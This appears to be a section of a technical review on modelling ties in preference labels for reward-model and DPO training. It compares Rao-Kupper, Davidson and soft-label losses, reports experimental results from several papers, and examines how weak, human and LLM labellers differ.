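Two papers introduced in earlier sections use the Rao-Kupper model under other names. Guo and colleagues call it the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model. They derive it by counting a difference as a win only if it exceeds a threshold α, and they write the tie parameter as φ = e^α. TODO is the DPO loss based on this model. The "Bradley-Terry model with ties" in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* has the same formula, with the parameter written as θ. Because the probability model is the same, differences between these papers' results come from their data, settings and training methods.

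*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* also analyses what happens if labellers have a threshold but the form has no tie option. It assumes that they toss a fair coin whenever they would have called a tie. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the resulting labels learns the margin

d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²) e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν e^(−d))]

The logarithm has the opposite sign to d, so the learned margin is too close to zero. The shrinkage is never more than ln((1 + ν²)/(2ν)), which is 0.51 when ν = 3. At d = 1 the shrinkage is 0.23, which gives the learned margin of 0.77 in the example.

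This matters because many real margins are small. The paper cites an earlier study of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which the average margin across ten reward models was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of the pairs. For datasets without tie labels, the paper proposes building the shrinkage term into the loss, so that the model's margin returns to its true size. The correction requires knowing ν, which cannot be determined from forced labels alone, and it assumes that labellers picked either response with equal probability when they saw a tie.

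The shrinkage preserves the order of any two responses, so a trainer who only wants to rank pairs can ignore it. With three or more responses, it causes a slight inconsistency. If ν = 3, A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1, the formula gives 0.77 for each step, or 1.54 in total, but 1.61 for A against C. No set of scores matches all three differences, so the result is exact only when the comparisons don't overlap, which they typically don't in reward-modelling data.

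### Setting the tie parameter

Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson. A trainer with better information can replace the assumption. If t is the share of ties on pairs that are known to be even, like those in the collection procedure, then

Rao-Kupper: ν = (1 + t) / (1 − t)

Davidson: ν = t / (1 − t)

With t = 0.8, the values are 9 and 4. The tie rate of the whole dataset can't be used as t, because the dataset also includes pairs with an obvious winner, which labellers rarely mark as ties.

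Guo and colleagues set α = 0.5, so ν is about 1.65 and even pairs tie only 24% of the time. They report that performance changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.8, which gives tie rates of about 5% to 38% on even pairs. Chen and colleagues use a value equivalent to α = 1.10, which is above this range.

The model can also learn the parameter. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models preference labels with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the range of possible margins into intervals, one for each grade of preference. With three answers (A, tie and B) and thresholds at −α and α, the tie probability is the same as Rao-Kupper's. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model.

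They prove that if the model already places every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by a number greater than one lowers the loss further, so they can grow without limit. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squared size of the thresholds. They also prove that the thresholds must be symmetric around zero if preferences don't depend on which response comes first. Asymmetric thresholds could fit a labeller's habit of favouring the first response, but shuffling the order is a simpler way to handle it.

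Learning the parameter changes what ties mean to the model. Take the vote on two writing styles from the previous section, with 60 votes for the first, 40 for the second and 900 ties, and suppose it is the whole dataset:

| Loss | Tie parameter | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | None | 0.41 |
| Balanced or soft labels | None | 0.04 |
| Rao-Kupper, fixed | 3 | 0.04 |
| Rao-Kupper, learned | About 19 | 0.21 |
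| Davidson, fixed | 1 | 0.08 |
| Davidson, learned | About 9 | 0.41 |

If the tie parameter is fixed, 900 ties are strong evidence that the styles are about equal. If it is learned, the ties can instead be explained by labellers missing most differences, so the 100 people who chose a side have more effect on the estimated margin. In Davidson's model with a learned parameter, that margin is the same as if the ties had been dropped.

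Either explanation could be right, and the votes are not enough to tell which. In a real dataset, all pairs share one tie parameter, ν, so pairs with large differences help to determine it. Including some pairs known to be evenly matched helps more, because their tie rate gives ν directly.

### Comparing the gradients

The table shows how strongly each loss pulls on the margin when the pair is tied and how strongly it pushes the margin up when the label is A.

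| Loss | Tie, d = 0 | Tie, d = 1 | Tie, d = 3 | Label A, d = 0 | Label A, d = 1 | Label A, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 up or down | 0.27 up or 0.73 down | 0.05 up or 0.95 down | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Balanced or soft labels | 0 | 0.23 down | 0.45 down | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 1.65 (TODO) | 0 | 0.44 down | 0.89 down | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
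| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 0 | 0.37 down | 0.85 down | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0 | 0.12 down | 0.32 down | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Under Rao-Kupper, raising the tie parameter reduces how strongly a tied label pushes the two responses' rewards together. The model then assigns ties a higher probability, so each tied label produces a smaller update.

The strength of a tie's pull is a poor guide to how much damage a false tie does, because the clear labels push back with different strengths under each loss. Suppose A is better, and labellers pick A 90% of the time and call a tie the other 10%. The margin d settles at 2.9 with balanced labels, 3.3 with Rao-Kupper (ν = 3) and 5.9 with Davidson (ν = 1). At d = 3, a tie pulls only half as hard under balanced labels as under Rao-Kupper, but each label for A pushes only a little over a third as hard.

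Much of the gap between 2.9 and 5.9 is due to scale. If each tie counts as half a win, Davidson's formula with ν = 1 gives A a score of σ(d/2), so its margins are twice as large as the Bradley-Terry margins for the same labels. Anyone who switches losses should therefore expect the size of the rewards to change and retune any later step that depends on it, such as the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting point during reinforcement learning.

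Liu and colleagues argue that tie models are needlessly complicated for reward models. Training an assistant requires only a score for each response, they say, whereas forecasting football results requires the probability of a draw. The tie model also adds a parameter to tune, and they expect a five-grade version to need two more. The first objection seems right, since nobody uses the predicted tie rate once the reward model is finished. The second is weaker now that Afsharrad and colleagues can learn the thresholds from data. The remaining argument for a tie model is its treatment of clear preferences, which is an advantage only if labellers behave as though they had a threshold.

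### Graded labels as targets

Soft labels also work for forms with more than three answers. Liu and colleagues convert each answer to a number Z between 0 and 1 and use it as the target. A label for A becomes 1, a tie becomes 0.5 and a label for B becomes 0, while "slightly better" might become 0.75. When Z is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(Z/(1 − Z)), which is 1.1 for Z = 0.75. With an ordinary label for A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

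Afsharrad and colleagues describe two other ways developers have used grades. The margin loss, from Llama 2, is −ln σ(d − m), where m might be 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". This is the Rao-Kupper loss for a clear preference, with a threshold the trainer sets separately for each grade. The scaled loss, from HelpSteer2, is −m ln σ(d), so a strong preference counts two or three times as much as a weak one. Neither loss handles ties, because the margin loss requires a winner and the natural weight for a tie in the scaled loss is m = 0, which is equivalent to dropping the tie.

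Afsharrad and colleagues object that the numbers in all these methods, including soft labels, are arbitrary. The words "slightly better" don't determine whether the target should be 0.75 or 0.65. The objection doesn't apply to ties, because if swapping the two responses leaves the label unchanged, 0.5 is the only possible target. For the other grades, Liu and colleagues propose putting the number in the labelling instructions, which would define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would think A better than B.

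This changes the question, so a labeller who firmly prefers the plain list of cocktails, but knows that half of readers would prefer the chattier one, should now answer "same". A tie would then cover both the split crowd and the indifferent crowd from the previous section. That is acceptable for a reward model meant to reflect average taste, because both crowds imply a margin of zero.

### Why finer labels help

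The theory behind ordinal feedback rests on one assumption, which Liu and colleagues call marginal unbiasedness. For every pair, the average of Z over labellers must equal the share of the population that prefers A:

E[Z] = P(A preferred by the population)

Individual labellers may be far off. The paper compares them to the crowd at an English fair whose 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

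Suppose 80% of the population prefers A. Forced labels satisfy the condition if 80% of them are 1 and 20% are 0. With a tie option, labels satisfy it if 60% are 1 and 40% are 0.5, since 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The average is the same, but the labels are less scattered:

| Answers allowed | Labels with an average of 0.8 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 0.16 |
| A, tie or B | 60% at 1, 40% at 0.5 | 0.06 |
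| Five grades, spaced 0.25 apart | 20% at 1, 80% at 0.75 | 0.01 |
| The exact share | All at 0.8 | 0 |

The middle rows use the two grades closest to 0.8. Labellers could also satisfy the condition with a wider spread of grades, but they would lose some of the benefit. For example, if they never used the tie option, the second row would match the first.

The loss is linear in Z, so its average over many labels depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, every format in the table therefore produces the same reward model. Finer labels help when data is limited and the model can fit random noise.

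Liu and colleagues measure this risk with Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory. It is calculated by attaching a random sign, +1 or −1, to each training pair, then searching the class of possible reward models for the one whose losses line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average alignment over many draws of the signs. If it is high, the class is flexible enough to fit noise. The usual upper bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training pairs and its loss on new pairs includes this complexity.

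Their proof treats a forced label as a finer label plus a coin toss. Replacing each 0.5 in a set of three-way labels with 0 or 1 at random gives the same distribution as forced labels for the same pairs. For any reward model chosen in advance, the tosses don't change the expected loss. But the best-aligned model is chosen after the tosses, so it can fit their outcomes. The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima, so the complexity with ties is no greater than with forced labels, and the complexity with exact shares is no greater than with ties. The same argument applies to DPO.

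The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It concerns a term in an upper bound, and the bound may be much larger than the real error. The theorem also assumes that labellers meet the unbiasedness condition in every format. Liu and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing the labels from the probabilities of a large existing reward model, so their encouraging results don't test whether people or other labellers meet the condition.

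### When labellers are biased

Suppose the labellers in the last example call ties too often, answering A 40% of the time and tie 60% of the time. The average label is then 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the margin settles at 0.85 instead of 1.39. More labels of the same kind only bring the estimated margin closer to 0.85. Finer grades have the same effect, because they reduce the scatter of the labels without correcting their average.

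Even honest labellers with a threshold can break the condition. At a true margin of 1, a labeller who is forced to choose and follows their faint impression picks A 73.1% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts. If the same person has a tie option and a Rao-Kupper threshold with ν = 3, the average label falls from 0.731 to 0.683. The two formats give the same average only if people who would have called a tie choose at random when forced. Asking labellers to pick a winner on a sample of their ties, as in the collection procedure, tests whether they do. If they choose the better response well over half the time, a target of 0.5 is too low for that response, and the trainer should prefer forced labels, finer grades or a tie model.

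Learned thresholds can correct some labeller biases. Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade and found that their reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, barely changed even when they shifted every label. A labeller who calls too many pairs ties, whatever the responses say, causes this kind of error, and wider thresholds correct it. A bias that depends on the content of the responses is harder to correct, because the thresholds are the same for every pair.

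A preference for length is such a bias. Suppose that on evenly matched pairs, labellers call a tie 80% of the time, pick the longer response 15% of the time and pick the shorter one 5% of the time. Dropping the ties gives the longer response a spurious margin of ln(15/5), or 1.10. Balanced labels reduce this to 0.20, and Rao-Kupper with ν = 3 gives about 0.22. Including the ties dilutes the bias because they outnumber the other labels, but no loss in this section removes it, since a shared bias and a shared preference produce the same labels. Marginal unbiasedness doesn't remove it either, because it is defined by what the population prefers. If most people like padded answers, labels that favour padding satisfy the condition.

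The appeal to crowds also fails when one model labels every pair, because it makes the same errors on the same kind of response and no other labellers offset them. Liu and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's probabilities. These probabilities vary less than labels sampled from them, which lowers the complexity term. But if the teacher's estimates are off, the student incurs an additional loss that remains however many pairs the teacher labels.

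## What training experiments with ties have found

Researchers have tested training with ties on both reward models and policies, meaning assistants trained directly with DPO. They usually judge a reward model by how often it scores the preferred response higher, and a policy by the quality of the text it writes.

Most ties in these experiments came from scoring models. Chen and colleagues write that they knew of no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties, because labelling guidelines typically exclude them. The results therefore show how losses handle pairs with similar scores, but are weaker evidence of what happens when people choose "tie" themselves.

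### Reward models trained on finer labels

Liu and colleagues compared answer formats by labelling the same pairs in several ways. They started from Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs that records only a winner for each. They used an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters to score both responses in each pair, then converted the difference in scores into a probability that one was better. They made four sets of labels from these probabilities and used each set to train two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, as reward models. They repeated each training run five times.

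The table shows the average percentage of pairs that the reward models ranked correctly. The familiar pairs came from the training dataset but were not used for training, and the unfamiliar pairs came from RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, familiar | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| A, tie or B | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
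| Five grades | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

On familiar pairs, adding a tie option raised accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance because repeated runs with the same labels had a standard deviation of at least 0.3 points. On RewardBench, the tie option raised accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models, well beyond the variation between runs. Increasing the number of answer options from three to five added less than one point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

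The gain would probably be smaller with human labels, because the forced-choice labels here were very noisy, which left finer labels a lot of noise to remove. The trained models' losses against the large model's probabilities were about 0.57, as one would expect if the large model typically gave the better response a probability of around 74%. A forced label drawn from that probability is wrong about a quarter of the time.

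The large model also topped the RewardBench leaderboard when Liu and colleagues chose it. Finer labels pass on more of its judgement to the small models, so part of their improvement on RewardBench may come from copying a model that already did well on it. Ties from human labellers would not give the small models this advantage.

### How many ties to include

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs, varied the share that were ties, and gave each tie a target of one half. The last two columns show each model's loss against the large model's probabilities, where lower is better.

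| Share of ties | Llama, familiar | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, familiar | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, loss | Gemma, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

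Liu and colleagues conclude that including some ties improves learning. On familiar pairs, every mixture with ties beat the set without them by 0.4 to 1.7 points, although several of these gains are within the variation between runs. The evidence from RewardBench is weaker. Only a 25% share of ties helped both models, and the gain for Llama was just 0.1 points. The results don't point to an ideal share.

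The losses changed much more than the accuracies. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69, which is why both models trained only on ties ended there. Gemma trained without ties ranked nearly 94% of familiar pairs correctly, but its loss was 6.48, far worse than if it had given every response the same score. It must have assigned enormous margins, including to pairs that the large model rated as close. Replacing a quarter of the clear labels with ties reduced its loss to 0.60.

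Accuracy does not measure this improvement, because it depends only on which response scores higher. The size of the margin matters later, when reinforcement learning trains the assistant to raise its score. If a reward model assigns a large margin to a trivial difference, training strongly rewards the assistant for exploiting that difference. Liu and colleagues did not train an assistant against their reward models, so the practical benefit of better margins is a prediction that they did not test.

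It is also hard to say how much the reward models learned from the ties. With 75% ties, the training set had only 8,192 clear pairs, but the models did about as well as with 32,768. Either the ties made up for the missing clear labels, or 8,192 clear pairs were enough by themselves. Liu and colleagues expect that dropping the ties would have given worse results because it leaves less data, but none of the five conditions tested this by training a model on the 8,192 clear pairs alone.

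### Ties in ordinary DPO

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues trained policies for translation and summarisation. For translation they used BLOOMZ-mt-7B, a multilingual language model. In the 2024 version of the work, they used it to generate 32 translations of each source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

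For summarisation, Chen and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B and TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of online posts. The dataset had no tie labels, so they first trained a model with DPO on all of it and calculated the model's implicit reward margin for every pair. For each post, they relabelled the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. This turned about 14,000 pairs, or 15% of the data, into ties.

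Ordinary DPO cannot accept ties, so Chen and colleagues gave each tied pair a nominal winner for training. In translation, they picked the response with the slightly higher BLEURT score. They then compared DPO on the clear pairs alone with DPO on the clear and tied pairs together. They repeated this for several values of β, the constant that controls how close DPO keeps the model to its reference copy.

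Adding ties made the results worse on all three tasks, and the best translations and summaries came from models trained on clear pairs alone. Models trained with ties also stayed closer to the reference copy, as measured by KL divergence. To calculate KL divergence, divide the probability that the trained model gives a text by the probability that the reference copy gives it, take the logarithm, and average over texts generated by the trained model. A value of zero means that both models give every text the same probability.

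The same tied pairs did not cause this harm when Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model. Both variants matched the quality of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs, at a smaller KL divergence. Chen and colleagues did not tune the tie parameters.

### Why nominal winners do harm

Half of the pairs in the translation data were ties. Ordinary DPO gives a tied pair a gradient weight of 0.5 when its margin is near zero. The model trained with ties gave new clear pairs an average margin of 2.4, where DPO gives a clear pair a weight of only 0.08. At those margins, the tied pairs would supply about 86% of the total gradient weight, even though they contain almost no information about which translation is better.

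The model also can't fit these labels by learning more about translation. The nominal winner's BLEURT score is only slightly higher, so a word choice that wins in one tied pair may lose in another. Chen and colleagues observed this during training on Chinese-to-English translation. The margins on tied pairs hardly moved, and the loss on them rose while the loss on clear pairs fell. Margins on clear pairs grew, but much less than without the ties.

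A tie-aware loss removes the conflict, because a tied pair contributes no gradient at a margin of zero and the clear pairs determine the direction of training. The same is true of balanced labels, where each tied pair is entered in both orders. Chen and colleagues' main comparison is between naming a winner for each tie and modelling the tie explicitly, and it does not include DPO with balanced labels. It is strong evidence against naming winners, but it gives no reason to prefer Rao-Kupper or Davidson to the simpler balanced loss, which has a very similar gradient on ties.

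### Whether the benefit is only regularisation

Ties regularise training by keeping the policy near the reference copy. The effect was stronger in translation, where half the pairs were ties, than in summarisation, where far fewer were. Raising β has the same effect and needs no extra data, so a trainer might see no reason to use ties.

Chen and colleagues trained each method at several values of β, and their results count against this explanation. At the same KL divergence from the reference copy, the tie-aware models produced better translations and summaries than models trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs. If ties worked only like a larger β, the quality should have been the same. Ordinary DPO with nominal winners also stayed close to the reference copy, but its quality fell.

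The margins on new pairs support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues built a test set of 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of Chinese-to-English translations from a different year's data. The table shows the average margin on clear pairs and the standard deviation of the margin on tied pairs, and this report adds the ratio between the two.

| Training | β | Clear pairs, average | Tied pairs, standard deviation | Ratio |
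|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 0.1 | 8.2 | 13.2 | 0.6 |
| DPO, ties with nominal winners | 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Davidson | 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 1.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| DPO, ties with nominal winners | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Davidson | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Shrinking every margin by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged. Raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 improved the ratio for ordinary DPO on clear pairs from 0.6 to 1.3, so stronger regularisation helped. But the tie-aware models had higher ratios at both settings, which suggests they had learned something about which pairs are close.

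The model in the first row, which was trained without ties, was usually almost certain that one translation in a tied pair was better, although BLEURT scored the two almost equally. Its average margin on tied pairs was only 0.7 because preferences in opposite directions cancelled out. Training on clear pairs alone had never penalised it for such confidence.

Chen and colleagues also used the margins to classify each test pair as clear or tied, applying the Rao-Kupper formula with β at 0.1. The model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 33% of the ties, and the Rao-Kupper model correctly classified 72%. Accuracy on the clear pairs fell from 87% to 75% because the Rao-Kupper model classified more of them as tied, but overall accuracy rose from 60% to 73%.

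These tests do not rule out every form of regularisation. The Rao-Kupper loss also changes how the model learns from clear pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that, on those pairs, it is the same as an existing DPO variant that adds a fixed offset to the margin. Some of the benefit might come from this offset, and training the Rao-Kupper variant on clear pairs alone would show how much.

### Two further tests of tie models

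Experiments with TODO give some support for the offset. Guo and colleagues trained policies from Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, two openly available language models, and compared TODO with ordinary DPO. They report that TODO modelled preferences more accurately, both on data like the training set and on other data, and that the finished assistants did better on general tests. But they also report strong results for TODO on ordinary two-way preferences, so ties in the data cannot explain all of its advantage.

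*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* reports that fine-tuning with its tie model, which is again the Rao-Kupper model, beat fine-tuning with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The study had no human-labelled dataset that included ties, so it simulated them using labels from openly available language models. The result adds some support for the Rao-Kupper loss on data with many ties, but it does not test whether human ties follow the Rao-Kupper formula.

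### True ties and small differences

Whether a close pair should count as a tie depends on why it is close. The translation pairs in Chen and colleagues' main experiments had nearly identical BLEURT scores. If 32 scores are spread at random over a range, the closest two typically differ by about a thousandth of the distance between the best and the worst. But equal BLEURT scores don't prove equal quality, and a bilingual reader might well prefer one translation. The experiments also used BLEURT to score the finished translations, so a difference it doesn't detect could not have affected the results.

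The tied summaries are less certain to be equally good. Human labellers had chosen a winner in every pair, and the implicit reward margin was small because a DPO model had not learned to separate them. Some pairs were probably even. In others, one summary may have been better in a way that a 2.8-billion-parameter model could not detect, or the label may have been wrong. Treating all of them as ties discards whatever the labellers knew, but ordinary DPO produced better summaries when trained without these pairs.

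In Landesberg's 2026 experiment, GPT-5 was right on 66.3% of the close pairs and 94.1% of the widely separated ones. By the standard measure, one label on a widely separated pair carries about as much information as nine on close pairs. Close pairs from a capable labeller are therefore weak evidence, but a trainer with thousands of them has little reason to discard them all. Soft labels, here with a target of about 0.66, suit them better than full wins do.

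Chen and colleagues later put pairs in which both responses are good to a different use. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of which the model solved 70.9% before this training. The model answered each problem eight times, and when all eight answers were correct, two chosen at random became a tied pair. These are true ties if only correctness matters, although one solution may be explained better than the other.

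The tie-aware variants scored higher than ordinary DPO on this test, which Chen and colleagues attribute to better preservation of correct answers. A likely reason is that problems the model always solves yield no wrong answers to pair with right ones, so training only on clear pairs leaves these problems out. Ties bring them back into the training data and discourage the model from changing its preferences among answers that were already right. This protection is incomplete because a tie fixes only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so both could become less likely together without changing the tied pair's loss.

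Ties between correct answers also regularise the model, but they target prompts where it has least to gain from changing. Raising β keeps the model closer to the reference model on all prompts, including problems it gets wrong.

In a second Chinese-to-English experiment, Chen and colleagues treated two translations as tied when different automatic metrics ranked them in opposite orders. These ties reflect conflicts between criteria rather than close calls, and the translations may differ greatly, for example if one is more fluent and the other more faithful. The tie-aware variants beat ordinary DPO on every metric. Chen and colleagues reported each method's best result from five values of β, which makes every method look better but does not obviously favour any of them. The 2025 conference version claims that ties improve performance in translation and mathematics, whereas the earlier experiments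 had found only equal performance with less drift.

### Choosing a loss

The experiments give the clearest evidence against naming a winner for each tie, which did worse than dropping the ties in all three of Chen and colleagues' main tests. The evidence on whether to drop ties or use a loss that accepts them varies with what is being trained and where the ties come from.

| Situation | Loss the evidence favours | Evidence |
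|---|---|---|
| Few ties, policy | Drop them, or use Rao-Kupper or Davidson to limit drift | Thin: one summarisation task with 15% ties, inferred by a model |
| Few ties, reward model | Drop them or use balanced labels | Very thin: the smallest share tested was 25%, with little change in accuracy |
| Many ties, policy | Rao-Kupper or Davidson | Moderate against nominal winners; thin against balanced labels |
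| Many ties, reward model | Balanced or soft labels, with enough clear pairs alongside | Thin: one study of two small models, with much better margins but uncertain gains in accuracy |
| Ties inferred from scores, reward model | Soft labels calculated from the score difference | Moderate for unfamiliar data, if the scoring model is accurate |
| Ties inferred from scores, policy | Rao-Kupper or Davidson when the gap is negligible | Moderate for translation, where the same metric chose the ties and judged the results |
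| Graded labels, reward model | Soft labels | Thin: simulated grades only, and little gain from five grades over three |
| Graded labels, policy | Soft labels | Very thin: supported by theory, with no direct test in these experiments |

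## Comparing weak, human and strong labellers under forced choice

Preference labels can come from crowdworkers, experts, a large model prompted to act as a judge, or a small model trained on some human labels. Most studies that compare these labellers make them pick a winner for every pair, or remove the ties before training. Forced choice makes labellers pick a winner even when they are unsure, so the comparisons partly measure how each labeller guesses.

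### What makes one labeller better than another

One labeller could be considered better than another because it agrees more often with ordinary people, agrees more often with experts or verified answers, repeats its own verdicts more reliably, costs less per label, or supplies labels that train a better model. The same labellers can rank differently on these measures.

How often a labeller agrees with people depends on which people it is compared with. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the labels in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs on a scale that allowed ties. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On another 14.4%, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

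Both groups still ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so it may not benefit from this cancellation, but Jha did not train one to test this.

Jha also had three openly available models judge 2,500 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The agreement figures cover only the pairs on which a judge gave consistent verdicts.

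| Judge | Verdict changes with the order | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.6% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 23.7% | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The least consistent judge had the highest agreement with both crowdworkers and experts. This may be partly because excluding its inconsistent verdicts removed nearly half of its pairs and probably left the easier ones. All three judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, so checking a judge only against crowdworkers will make it look better than checking it against experts.

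Consistency is also weak evidence of good labels, because a labeller that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. Inconsistency is more informative. When Jha changed only one judge's answer format, the judge agreed with its earlier verdicts on 47.2% of 500 pairs.

Experts are an imperfect standard too. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports separately and agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed the disputed cases, agreement rose to about 85%. Verified answers avoid this problem, but they exist only for tasks such as mathematics and code.

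*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates, without citing data, that a human comparison costs $2 to $5 and a large model's about a tenth of that. A label that is right 75% of the time carries about as much information as three labels that are right 65% of the time. At a tenth of the price, the less accurate labels would be the better buy, provided their errors are random. Buying more labels does not reduce bias, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as any difference between a model's preference probabilities and those of people.

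The most direct measure of a labeller is the quality of a model trained on its labels, but the test pairs need labels too. *TIGER* (2026) trained separate reward models on different language models' ratings of research ideas. On pairs labelled by Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward model trained on Haiku's ratings beat the one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's by 9.0 percentage points. On pairs labelled by Gemini 3.7 Flash, the one trained on Gemini's ratings beat the one trained on Terra's by 8.4 points. Testing every reward model on one labeller's labels therefore gives that labeller an advantage.

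### A labeller with 125 million parameters

The best-known evidence for weak labellers comes from *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024). Its main dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. After filtering, the dataset had about 100,000 training pairs and 11,000 test pairs.

Tao and Li split the training pairs into two parts and kept the human labels on only one. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on this part, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. OPT-125M then labelled the other part by marking the response with the higher implicit reward in each pair as preferred.

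The students, the stronger models that learned from these labels, had 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Tao and Li first trained each student to imitate the responses the labeller chose, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained the same students on the same pairs with the original human labels.

They measured success mainly by gold reward, the average score that a separate, larger reward model gives to a student's answers on the test prompts. They also tried two other small labellers:

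| Source of the labels | Gold reward, OPT-1.3B student | Gold reward, Mistral-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |

The weak labels matched or beat the human ones in most cases, and also did so on TL;DR, the summarisation dataset. When Tao and Li kept only a sixteenth of the human labels, about 6,000 pairs, the OPT-1.3B student trained on weak labels still scored close to the one trained on human labels.

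For OPT-1.3B, the advantage of weak labels over human labels is too small to show that weak labels are better. Over five further random splits, the average gold reward was 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. The reported variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35 and 0.37, each more than twice the difference. The gap for Mistral-7B is larger, but Tao and Li did not repeat that comparison across splits.

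Larger labellers did not help much. OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, trained in the same way as OPT-125M, produced labels that gave about the same results, and GPT-4's labels were sometimes worse. However, GPT-4 was only prompted, whereas the other labellers were trained on thousands of HH-RLHF labels. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of training on the right labels than about the effect of labeller size.

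### Where the weak labeller goes wrong

OPT-125M agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs, which seems too low for labels that train good students. To investigate, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B separately on the pairs where the two labels matched and the pairs where they differed. As a control, they reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, which gave the same rate of agreement.

| Training labels | Agreement with human labels | Gold reward |
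|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, all pairs | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Weak labels, matching pairs only | 100% | 4.78 |
| Weak labels, mismatching pairs only | 0% | 4.01 |
| Randomly reversed labels, all pairs | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Randomly reversed labels, unreversed pairs only | 100% | 4.57 |
| Randomly reversed labels, reversed pairs only | 0% | 1.53 |

Two sets of labels with identical agreement rates produced students whose scores differed by 0.93. The student scored about 2.2 before any fine-tuning. Training on even the mismatching weak labels raised its score well above that, while training on the randomly reversed labels lowered it.

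The difference comes from which pairs are mislabelled. When OPT-125M agreed with the human label, the response it chose had a gold reward 2.27 higher than the other on average. When it disagreed, its choice scored 0.36 lower on average, but still scored higher in 44.3% of these cases. So most of the disagreements were over close pairs, where choosing the wrong response does little harm, while random reversals also affect pairs with an obvious winner.

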